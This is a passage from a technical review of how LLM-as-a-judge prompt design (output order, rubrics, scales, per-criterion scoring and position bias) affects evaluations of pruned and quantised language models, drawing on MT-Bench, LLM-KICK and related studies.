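*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) reports a larger effect. GPT models rated each of 25 sets of dialogues ten times for faults such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 when it wrote only a score, 3.26 when it wrote the score and then its reasons, and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. The first two averages are close, as one would expect if reasons written afterwards cannot affect the score. But order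 made almost no difference to the November 2023 version, which gave 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first. The experiment shows that order can change GPT-4's scores substantially, but it doesn't show which order is more accurate, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings.

A shift of two points on a ten-point scale is several times the loss that most compression studies are designed to detect, so scores from prompts with different output orders are not comparable, even if the questions and the judge are the same. Output order may also partly explain why LLM-KICK's score for the dense Vicuna-7B is so much higher than Zheng and colleagues'. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the older GPT-4 gave higher scores when the score came first, and of the two Vicuna-7B studies, only LLM-KICK puts the score first. But the two studies also differ in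 other ways, and nobody has separated the causes.

Asking for the explanation before the score doesn't always work better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used an open-weight judge, OLMo2-32B, to rate short continuations of text from 0 to 2. Its ratings agreed better with human annotations when the score came before the explanation. This order also let the researchers stop the reply after about 10 tokens instead of 150. Rating a short text on three levels may require so little reasoning that a written explanation mainly adds opportunities for error. Grading a solution to a mathematics problem takes more reasoning, so the same result may not hold there.

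*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the judge's written explanation and checked how consistent the verdicts remained. On easy pairs, most judges, including many strong ones, became less consistent. On hard pairs, the weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly. A dense model and its compressed copy produce few easy pairs, so the benefit of asking a top judge for an explanation is least certain in compression research.

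Leaving out the explanation lowers the cost and also makes it easier to measure how strongly a judge prefers one answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has five open-weight judges reply with a single token, A or B, and records the probability of each letter. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.52 would print the same verdict as one that gives it 0.98, but the probabilities show that only the second has a clear preference. This could be useful when the answers are nearly identical. One version of the prompt tells the judge to check the facts "internally" before it chooses, but because the judge can't write out its reasoning, any check has to happen in the computation behind that single token.

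A judge may give its score before its analysis even when the prompt asks for analysis first. The judge prompt in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) includes the instruction "Briefly analyze first", but the JSON format at its end lists the score before the evidence and the reasoning. A judge that goes straight to the JSON and fills in the fields in order will score first. The researchers average three separate calls, which reduces random variation but would not change the order within each call.

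The form of the verdict matters as well as its place. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT either score both answers or name the better assistant, and counted how often swapping the answers changed the result. When the verdict came first, the result changed on 82.5% of pairs with scores and 50.0% with a named winner. When ChatGPT explained first, and did so three times per pair, the figures were 35.0% and 42.5%. Scores were then the more consistent format, perhaps partly because they can be averaged. GPT-4, by contrast, was less consistent with scores. When Zheng and colleagues changed the verdict in the MT-Bench prompt from a letter to two scores, the share of pairs on which GPT-4's verdict stayed the same after a swap fell from 65.0% to 51.2%.

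### Separate prompts for code and mathematics

A general prompt gives the judge the same instructions for a proof and a blog post, so both benchmarks have special prompts for questions with checkable answers. LLM-KICK's coding prompt, for example, has GPT-4 review both submissions and suggest improvements. It also repeats the ordering problem, because it tells GPT-4 to give feedback "once you have carefully reviewed both submissions" but to output a line with two scores first. The mathematics prompt tells GPT-4 to examine how each assistant solved the problem and to consider the steps as well as the final answer.

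For mathematics and reasoning, Zheng and colleagues reduced the criteria to correctness and helpfulness and wrote two alternative prompts. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 has to solve the problem before comparing the answers with its own solution. This cut its failures from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. With the reference-guided prompt, GPT-4 starts by comparing both answers with a finished solution, which cut its failures to 3 in 20.

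When GPT-4 acts as a judge, it can get a sum wrong that it gets right on its own. In one problem, Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three parts as $100, $90 and $90, then wrote that they added up to $295. When asked the question without the two answers, it got $280. The number 295 was already in the judge prompt, which made it a likely continuation.

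The reply also shows the limits of asking for an explanation first. GPT-4 put the bracketed letter last, as the prompt required, but it opened its explanation by declaring the second assistant correct and did the sum afterwards. The reply therefore had the same weakness as one that gives the score first.

The step-by-step prompt does not always prevent this. It makes GPT-4 write its own solution before assessing the answers, but the answers are still in view as it writes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of counting the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10, which run from −14 to 4, making 19. One assistant gave the right number without any working, and the other set out the cases neatly but counted 20. GPT-4 copied the second assistant's solution, including the wrong count, and marked the correct answer as wrong. It solved the problem correctly when it was given the question without the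 answers.

If GPT-4 writes a reference solution in a separate request that doesn't include the answers being judged, it can't copy from them. GPT-4 must be able to solve the problem, or the solution has to come from another source.

Another of Zheng and colleagues' examples resembles a comparison between a compressed model and its original. The problem stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and asked whether it follows that bananas cost more than both. It does, but both assistants said it was false. GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, although it answered the question correctly when asked separately. A dense model and its compressed copy have mostly the same or similar weights and will often make the same mistake. Without a reference answer, GPT-4 may then treat their agreement as evidence that they are right and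 choose between them on style.

### Two-turn questions

Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, so a pairwise comparison involves two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each turn, and found that GPT-4 had trouble locating an assistant's earlier answers. In one case, the assistants had suggested ways to turn famous paintings into activities for children, and the user then asked for a concrete plan for "your second example". The first assistant's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and the second assistant's was the *Mona Lisa*. The first assistant correctly wrote a plan for the Dalí, but GPT-4 treated the *Mona Lisa* as the second example for both and marked the first assistant down for planning the wrong activity.

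They therefore put both complete conversations into one prompt, which greatly reduced such mix-ups. They also say they told GPT-4 to focus on the second question. That instruction is missing from the pairwise prompt in their appendix, though it appears in the prompt for grading one conversation against a reference. Anyone who copies the pairwise prompt should probably add it, since GPT-4 may otherwise judge the first turn again.

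Even with the right layout, a second-turn score depends partly on the first turn, because the model has to build on its own first answer and may carry an error forward. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit Llama-2-13B's score held up in the first turn but fell by 0.40 in the second. This could mean that longer conversations expose more damage, or that faults in the first answers, too small to lower the first-turn score, made the follow-ups harder. Giving the compressed and dense models the same first answer, such as the dense model's, and grading only what each writes next would distinguish these explanations.

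### Prompting strategies on newer judges

In 2026, Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, published a comparison of prompting strategies on five judges newer than GPT-4, in experiments from April to June 2025. The baseline was a minimal prompt for a verdict with reasons, and the step-by-step version required an explicit analysis before the verdict. The test material was 400 comparisons from MT-Bench with human votes, and 200 from LLMBar, a set in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the human labels:

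| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, step by step | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 70.5% |

Step-by-step analysis did not worsen any judge's results, but only Claude Sonnet 4's gains are large enough to be convincing. With 400 comparisons, the study could reliably detect differences of about four to five percentage points, and GPT-4o gained only 0.4 on MT-Bench. The prompt also differs from the one Zheng and colleagues wrote for mathematics, since it requires the judge to analyze the answers rather than solve the problem independently.

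Claude's improvement on MT-Bench came with fewer ties. With the baseline prompt it called 98 of the 400 pairs ties, nearly the same number as the human voters (97), though evidently often not the same pairs. With step-by-step analysis it called only 14, while GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 42. This could matter more than overall agreement when comparing a compressed model with its parent, because many of those pairs are about equal, and a judge that almost never declares a tie has to pick winners based on slight differences.

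Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten more recent judges, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All ten are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they write the reply. This weakens the case against putting the score first, because even the first token of the reply can depend on earlier reasoning. In their main test of correctness, a form of reference-guided grading, each judge saw a difficult question, an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified solution, and had to call the answer correct or incorrect. They varied the prompt from a bare instruction to a long text with worked examples and a step-by-step procedure, and set the reasoning effort to low or medium.

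The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and neither the prompt nor the reasoning effort made much difference. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of judge, prompt and effort agreed on an answer. This rule settled 553 of the 600 cases and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 90% on them.

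Prompt detail did change the kind of mistake judges made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer rather than failing a right one. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judges changed it by up to 56.1. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers, so the detailed prompt turns about six wrong passes into wrong failures. That number is small, but a compressed model may lose only a few correct answers out of several hundred. If its new errors are faulty steps in otherwise fluent solutions, as Li and colleagues often found in quantised models, a lenient judge will miss more of them and the measured loss will be smaller.

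## The rubric: several criteria, a scale and written feedback

The rubric also affects how many errors a judge lets pass. It consists of the criteria, the scale and any description of what each score means. The rubrics in the Vicuna template, MT-Bench and LLM-KICK's general prompt contain little more than a list of qualities and a range of numbers, so GPT-4 must decide how much each quality counts and what separates a 7 from an 8.

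### One overall score or a score for each criterion

With the Vicuna template, GPT-4 considers four criteria and gives each answer one overall score. LLM-KICK's test of news summaries also uses four criteria, but GPT-4 scores each one separately.

| Prompt | Criteria | What GPT-4 scores | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna template | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail | Each answer as a whole | 1 to 10 |
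| MT-Bench, single answer | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | The answer as a whole | 1 to 10 |
| LLM-KICK, general questions | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail, factual information, length | Each answer as a whole | 1 to 10 |
| LLM-KICK, news summaries | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | Each criterion | Pairs of numbers, such as 8 and 7 |

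In their main text, Jaiswal and colleagues give the general test's scale as 0 to 10 and name correctness and logic among the criteria, but the printed prompt has a scale of 1 to 10 and includes neither criterion. The prompt lists length without specifying whether a longer answer should score higher or lower.

An overall score hides the weight that GPT-4 gives to each criterion. Suppose the score is a weighted average,

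$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

where sₖ is GPT-4's opinion of the answer on criterion k and wₖ the weight of that criterion. Take an answer that earns 8 on all four Vicuna criteria, and let compression lower its accuracy to 5. With equal weights, the overall score falls to 7.25, a loss of 9%, which exceeds LLM-KICK's tolerance of 5%. If accuracy has a weight of only 0.1, the score falls to 7.7, a loss of 4%, and the model passes. This kind of damage is common. Jaiswal and colleagues found that compressed models often fail to give correct facts although their text stays fluent and coherent.

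Judges seem to weight criteria unequally. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models tested, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. Style may not have caused the overall preferences, since a better model can be better at both style and substance. Still, if style scores alone give the same ranking, the overall score is a poor way to find false statements in fluent text.

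*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how far a judge's overall verdicts follow from its scores on the separate criteria. It uses a regression to predict the verdict from those scores, including squared and interaction terms. The share of variation in verdicts that the regression explains ranges from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. About a quarter of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts therefore comes from random noise or from qualities that the rubric does not list.

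Listing criteria in the prompt is still worthwhile. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), removing them lowered the judge's correlation with human ratings more than removing the reference answer did.

### Several scores in one reply

Separate scores for each criterion should show which qualities a compressed model has lost. They do this less well when GPT-4 writes them all in one reply, because earlier scores can influence later ones.

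*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) measured this influence on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Experts had rated each summary on the four criteria that LLM-KICK also uses: coherence (how well the sentences work together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). GPT-4 scored all four in one reply, with coherence first. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. GPT-4's scores hardly ever reflected the fact that a well-organised summary can get the facts wrong.

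This correlation doesn't prove that the first score influenced the second, since GPT-4 might confuse the two criteria even in separate replies. Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence through the four positions, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.400 and 0.391 in the first two positions, and 0.359 and 0.368 in the last two. The decline is small and uneven, but confusion between criteria would not by itself make agreement depend on position.

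The order of the criteria has a clearer effect on newer judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges score summaries on four criteria and short stories on six, rotating the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position. Position made a statistically significant difference in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and reached 0.80 in the worst case. Many compression studies try to detect losses of about this size.

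Scoring the criteria in the same order for the dense and compressed models cancels a fixed effect of position, but not a tendency to move each score towards the previous one. Suppose pruning lowers coherence from 8 to 4 and leaves fluency at 8, but GPT-4 moves its fluency score halfway towards the coherence score it has just given. It then gives fluency a 6, and the researcher reports a false two-point loss in fluency.

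Jaiswal and colleagues conclude from LLM-KICK's results on summaries that compressed models preserve coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance surprisingly well. In their sample of GPT-4's output, one reply contains several pairs of scores, followed by a shared comment. If GPT-4 scored all the summaries this way, the four criteria are closer to one measurement than to four independent ones, which affects how much weight to give the results.

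A judge can also confuse criteria when it sees no earlier scores. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of change to texts, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that language models confused the criteria when scoring the results. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score summaries with the news article removed from the prompt. Nobody can judge relevance, meaning whether a summary selects the right content, without seeing the article, yet the model's relevance scores still agreed with the experts' to some extent (τ fell from 0.330 to 0.183). The scores must have reflected some other quality that tends to go with relevance.

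Human raters have the same weakness, called the halo effect, in which a good impression on one trait raises the ratings on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained human raters of essays. After allowing for the tendency of good essays to be good in several ways, it found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo effect. It also calls the question unresolved, because the results depended heavily on the statistical calibration. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. For SummEval, real links between the qualities cannot fully explain the correlated scores, since the experts' scores for the same kind of summaries were far less correlated.

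The usual remedy is to score one criterion per request, as Stureborg and colleagues recommend. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for the same reason. With four criteria, the 160 answers of MT-Bench need 640 requests per model instead of 160. These have to be separate requests rather than successive questions in one conversation, because scores from earlier rounds also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and supplied a random "prior score" below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1's new scores were on average 0.41 points lower than without this information, and a warning to disregard it did not reduce the effect in the case they tested. Part of the drop may come from the mention of a revision, but a separate request includes neither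 that mention nor a prior score.

### The scale and its described points

A wide scale may not be more sensitive than a narrow one, because judges use only part of it. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100, most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92, and almost never went below 60. If GPT-4 gives 90 to most good answers, an answer can get noticeably worse before its score changes.

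Very narrow scales have the opposite problem of producing many ties. With single scores from GPT-4, agreement with the experts was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10 and 0.383 from 1 to 100. Averaging ten replies, generated at a higher temperature (a setting that makes output more random), raised the five-point result to 0.397 but lowered the ten-point result to 0.389. These figures support the ten-point scale of MT-Bench, at least for GPT-4 on summaries.

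Judges also favour particular scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4o leaned towards 4 on a five-point scale, while DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all answers a 5. If an answer already has the top score, its score can fall but not rise, so the scale can't show an improvement.

A described scale says in words what each score means, which gives the judge something to match an answer against. How these descriptions are presented affects the scores. On 320 answers to MT-Bench questions, Li, Dou and colleagues changed 23% of GPT-4o's scores by listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5. Random order changed 28%, and using letters instead of numbers changed 20%. Most of the changes were a single point, and rerunning the same prompt would probably have changed some scores too. On another set of answers with human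 ratings, reversing the order slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation with those ratings, from 0.567 to 0.584. No single layout is correct, but a study has to use the same one for every model it compares.

Xu and colleagues explain this by treating a described scale as a multiple-choice question in which the judge favours certain places on the list. They rotated the order of five descriptions, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest on scales with three or five points and strongest on those with two or nine. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

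How well a judge scores also depends on the criterion. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examined whether judges follow the meaning of a scale or just its numbers. On SummEval, six of seven judges had the most trouble with coherence or relevance and the least with consistency, which they could check against the article. Similarly, a judge can check a compressed model's answer to a mathematics question against a reference solution.

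The most detailed described scale for this kind of work comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, sees one question and one answer, and rates the answer from 7 to 1. The labels below are Kaplan's, with the descriptions shortened:

| Rating | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Excellent | Complete and correct, with nothing to object to |
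| 6 | Good | Slightly awkward or missing something small, but fully usable |
| 5 | Acceptable | Some redundancy, a clumsy sentence, a small factual slip or a weak ending |
| 4 | Mediocre | Repetitive, off the question, visibly incomplete, or clearly wrong on a fact or in its logic |
| 3 | Poor | Mostly fails the request, but recognisable as an attempt |
| 2 | Bad | Largely incoherent, or falls apart part-way through |
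| 1 | Broken | Endless repetition or otherwise unusable text |

The lower half of the scale describes faults that heavy compression can cause, such as repetitive loops and text that becomes incoherent, which the Vicuna and MT-Bench criteria do not mention. The scale still combines correctness and form in one number, so a well-written answer with a clear factual error and a correct answer that keeps repeating itself both get a 4.

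Kaplan therefore adds two yes-or-no flags. An answer has *derailed* if it loses the thread, for example by looping on a phrase, abandoning the topic, becoming garbled or never ending. It has *recovered* if it returns to the task after a damaged stretch and finishes properly. The flags can show differences between models with a similar kind of compression. The judge marked 4.1% of answers from a 3-bit Qwen2.5-7B as derailed, but 36.4% of those from a 3-bit Llama-3.1-8B.

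The paper's main text describes the second flag as marking answers that get back on track, but under the rubric, the judge also marks an answer as recovered if it never went wrong. Most answers marked as recovered therefore never went wrong. To find real recoveries, a researcher has to count only the answers with both flags set.

### What written feedback can and cannot show

Scores measure how much a compressed model has lost, and written feedback can help to identify the kinds of failure behind that loss. Kaplan's judge gives a reason of at most 15 words for each rating. A researcher can sort these reasons into false facts, missed instructions, loops and early endings, then compare the counts for the dense and compressed models. The counts may also show that two copies with the same mean score fail in different ways.

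Feedback also makes scores easier to audit. If the judge rates an answer 9 but comments that its conclusion is wrong, either the score or the comment needs rechecking. Specific comments are the most useful because a person can check them more easily than a comment such as "slightly less detailed". In LLM-KICK's sample on a news story about a Senate race in Iowa, GPT-4 wrote that the pruned Vicuna's summary left out an earlier campaign appearance by Michelle Obama and the accusations against one candidate. A reader can confirm both omissions by comparing the summary with the story.

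The judge's written comments are not always true. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, reports that judges may misdescribe an answer, invent flaws or even change the task. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the judges' output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

A true comment is not evidence that compression did damage if the dense model's answer has the same fault. A comment may also omit faults, because fifteen words have room for only one or two. A judge that mentions a wrong date may leave out a repeated paragraph. Counts from short comments therefore show which faults were most noticeable to the judge, and may understate how often the others occur. A flag avoids this because the judge has to answer the same question for every text. The comment also may not be the reason for the score,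 particularly if the judge wrote the score first.

### A damaged answer and a rubric for it

LLM-KICK includes an answer from Vicuna-7B, pruned by magnitude to 10% sparsity, to a question about improving time management. The answer gives seven numbered tips: set goals, prioritise tasks, estimate how long each will take, use calendars and reminders, learn to say no, take breaks, and remove distractions. Machine-read copies of the figure contain garbled words such as "tade" for "take" and "stoy" for "stay". These look like text-recognition errors rather than effects of pruning, but if we suppose that a model wrote them, they make a convenient test of a rubric.

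Consider three damaged versions of the answer, all invented. One has the two misspelt words and is otherwise sound. In another, the fifth tip breaks down into "that time to that time to that time to", and the answer then continues normally with the sixth. The last is perfectly fluent but adds that three 40-minute tasks fit into an hour and a half, when they take two hours. The table shows which criteria should register each kind of damage:

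| Criterion | Misspelt words | Looping tip | False sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Barely | Partly | Partly |
| Relevance | No | Partly | No |
| Accuracy, factual information | No | No | Yes |
| Level of detail | No | Yes, a tip is lost | No |
| Length | No | Unclear | No |
| Coherence | No | Yes | No |
| Fluency | Yes | Yes | No |

Consistency is missing because there is no source text to check the answer against. Fluency is the only criterion that clearly covers the misspelt words, and none of the three prompts with an overall score lists it. GPT-4 may still lower the overall score for misspellings, though the rubric contains no instruction to do so. The loop's effect under LLM-KICK's general prompt is uncertain, because it makes the answer less detailed but longer.

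On Kaplan's scale, the misspelt version would probably get a 6 and the looping version a 4, with both flags set. The false sum would get a 5 if the judge considers it a small slip and a 4 if it considers it a clear error. The looping and false versions could therefore both get a 4, in which case only the flag for derailing would distinguish them.

A rubric for compressed models should keep these kinds of damage apart. The following one is untested, but it draws on the experiments above:

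| Criterion | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No errors | An error, but the main answer holds | The main answer is wrong |
| Instructions | Follows all of them | Misses one | Ignores the main request |
| Language | No garbled words or needless repetition | Some of either, but the meaning is clear | Mostly garbled or repetitive |

The judge gives a 4 or a 2 to answers in between, and its prompt includes a worked example of a 5 and a 1. It scores each criterion in a separate request. If the question has a right answer, the request for correctness includes a reference solution. Instruction following is a separate criterion because compressed models can write good prose but miss an instruction, as the 4-bit Llama-2-70B did when it left out the required opening sentence. A five-point scale may be too coarse for some judges, since GPT-4 did better with ten points, but five points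 are easier to describe clearly.

The judge also flags whether the answer loops, whether it stops early and, only if it contains a damaged stretch, whether it recovers. For every score below 5, the judge must quote the words at fault or name the missing item. A script can then search the answer for each quotation, which catches some invented flaws without a human reader.

Under this rubric, the misspelt version would get about 5 for correctness, 5 for instructions and 4 for language. The looping version would get 5, 5 and 3, with flags for looping and recovery, and the version with the false sum would get 3, 5 and 5. The last two would both total 13 despite their different faults, so the researcher should report a separate mean for each criterion, for both the dense and compressed models.

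## Position bias: how the order of two answers changes the verdict

Even with a fixed rubric, GPT-4 may change its verdict on two answers when they swap positions in the prompt. This is *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. It affects verdicts most when the two answers are about equally good, as those of a dense model and its lightly compressed copy usually are.

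### How often a swap changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues measured the bias by asking for every verdict twice, once in each order. For question i, let vᵢ¹² be the verdict on a given model (win, tie or loss) when its answer comes first, and vᵢ²¹ the verdict on the same model when its answer comes second. Over N questions, the *conflict rate* is

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[v_i^{12} \neq v_i^{21}\right]$$

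where the term in the sum is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. The verdicts refer to the model and not to its place, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a conflict rate of 100%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss.

The experiment used the 80 Vicuna questions and the Vicuna template, which tells the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. Vicuna-13B faced two opponents, ChatGPT and the much weaker chatbot Alpaca-13B:

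| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna-13B wins when first | Vicuna-13B wins when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

When GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B won on more than half of the questions if its answers came first, but on fewer than a quarter if the same answers came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, while ChatGPT, as a judge, strongly favoured the second.

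The win rates understate how often GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second, a difference of 22, but GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 questions. The remaining changes were in the opposite direction or between a tie and a loss. Vicuna-13B's win rate against Alpaca-13B was the same in both positions, but GPT-4 still changed four verdicts.

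Wang and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores. Order had a large effect on GPT-4's verdicts when the scores were within one point of each other, and a small effect when they were at least three points apart. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern from later work by Shi and colleagues.

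This pattern does not prove that the judge treats unequal answers more fairly. Suppose GPT-4 always gave the first answer one extra point. If two answers were worth 7 and 7.5, whichever came first would win. If they were worth 5 and 8, the better answer would win in both orders, even though the bonus was the same. The conflict rate measures how often the bias decides the result, which depends on the size of the bias and on how close the answers are in quality.

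### Two answers from the same model

Zheng and colleagues removed the difference between models altogether. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question of MT-Bench twice, with some randomness in its output, and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. One answer may still have been better than the other on a particular question, but neither set had any advantage overall. With the standard MT-Bench prompt, the results were:

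| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

(The rows do not all reach 100% because some replies had the wrong format.)

This is the closest of the early experiments to a test of mild compression, and it shows roughly how much a fixed order can distort the results. Suppose a compressed copy has lost no quality, its answer always comes second, and GPT-4 behaves as it did in this experiment. The copy gets half of the consistent verdicts, which make up 65% of the total, plus the 5% in which GPT-4 favours the second answer. With ties counted as half, its win rate is about 37.5% instead of 50%. If its answer always came first, its win rate would be about 62.5%, and compression would seem to have improved the model.

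GPT-4 and the other judges called a tie whenever the two answers were identical. Position bias appears once the answers differ slightly, so a researcher who checks a judge only with identical answers will miss it.

Changing the instructions did little to improve GPT-4's consistency. Removing the warning about position and the request for an explanation lowered it from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80. Renaming the assistants raised it from 65.0% to 66.2%. This had a much larger effect on Claude-v1, whose consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2% and whose remaining preference moved from the first answer to the second. GPT-4 did worst when asked for two scores, as in the Vicuna template and LLM-KICK, favouring the first answer on 46.2% of the pairs.

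Adding three sample judgments to the prompt had a larger effect. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 one in which the first answer won, one in which the second won and one tie. Consistency rose to 77.5%, with GPT-4 favoring the first answer in 10.0% of cases and the second in 12.5%. An undamaged copy in second place would now win about 51% of comparisons. But the longer prompt made each request four times as expensive, and GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's no better than before. The same examples switched GPT-3.5's preference from the first answer to the second, so they may not balance other judges.

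The bias also varied by subject. Judgments were consistent for 86% of the pairs in both mathematics and coding, compared with 42% in writing, 44% in science and technology, and 36% in the humanities. Order is therefore most likely to affect a compressed model's average on the open-ended questions. Consistent judgments in mathematics can still be wrong when GPT-4 has no reference solution.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the models processing text from left to right, but they left the study of its cause to later work.

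### When the compressed model always comes second

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of the pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, the weakest of the three. A compression study usually covers a similar range of quality gaps. Order can decide many verdicts at low sparsity, where the compressed model is nearly as good as its parent, but it hardly matters at high sparsity, where the damage is obvious.

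In the tests of AWQ and OmniQuant, GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. Jaiswal and colleagues do not mention doing this for LLM-KICK. In their sample of GPT-4's output on news summaries, the first summary comes from GPT-3.5 and the second from a copy of Vicuna-7B pruned to 10% sparsity. GPT-4 scores the first summary one point higher in every legible pair of scores. The GPT-3.5 summary may have been better, as GPT-4's comments suggest, but position bias could also explain the one-point lead. The summarization results are averages over three runs, which reduces random variation but does not remove the effect of a fixed order.

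If the compressed model did come second throughout, its scores can still be informative. Let q(s) be the score that the model deserves at sparsity s, and p(s) the number of points it loses by coming second. GPT-4 then reports q(s) − p(s), and the measured loss from pruning is

$$\text{measured loss} = \left[q(0) - q(s)\right] - \left[p(0) - p(s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the true loss. If the penalty is the same at every sparsity, the second bracket is zero and the bias cancels out. If the penalty depends on the gap between the two answers, some of the bias remains.

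The penalty can make the measured loss too small or too large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 points when the two answers are equally good, 0.3 when they are one point apart and 0.1 when they are three points apart. If the GPT-3.5 answers and the dense model's answers both deserve an 8, the dense model gets 7.5. A badly pruned copy that deserves a 5 gets 4.9, so the measured loss is 2.6 points instead of 3. If the GPT-3.5 answers deserve only a 7, the dense model gets 7.7. A pruned copy that deserves a 7 gets 6.5, because its answers are as good as GPT-3.5's and the penalty is therefore 0.5. The measured loss is then 1.2 points instead of 1.

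The published conflict rates can't show whether GPT-4's penalty behaves like this, since even a constant bonus for the first answer produces fewer conflicts when the gap in quality is wide. The problem is worse with win rates, where even a constant bonus doesn't cancel out, because it changes the winner only when the two answers are close, and pruning changes how often they are. If the order stays fixed, the mean scores LLM-KICK uses are safer than win rates.

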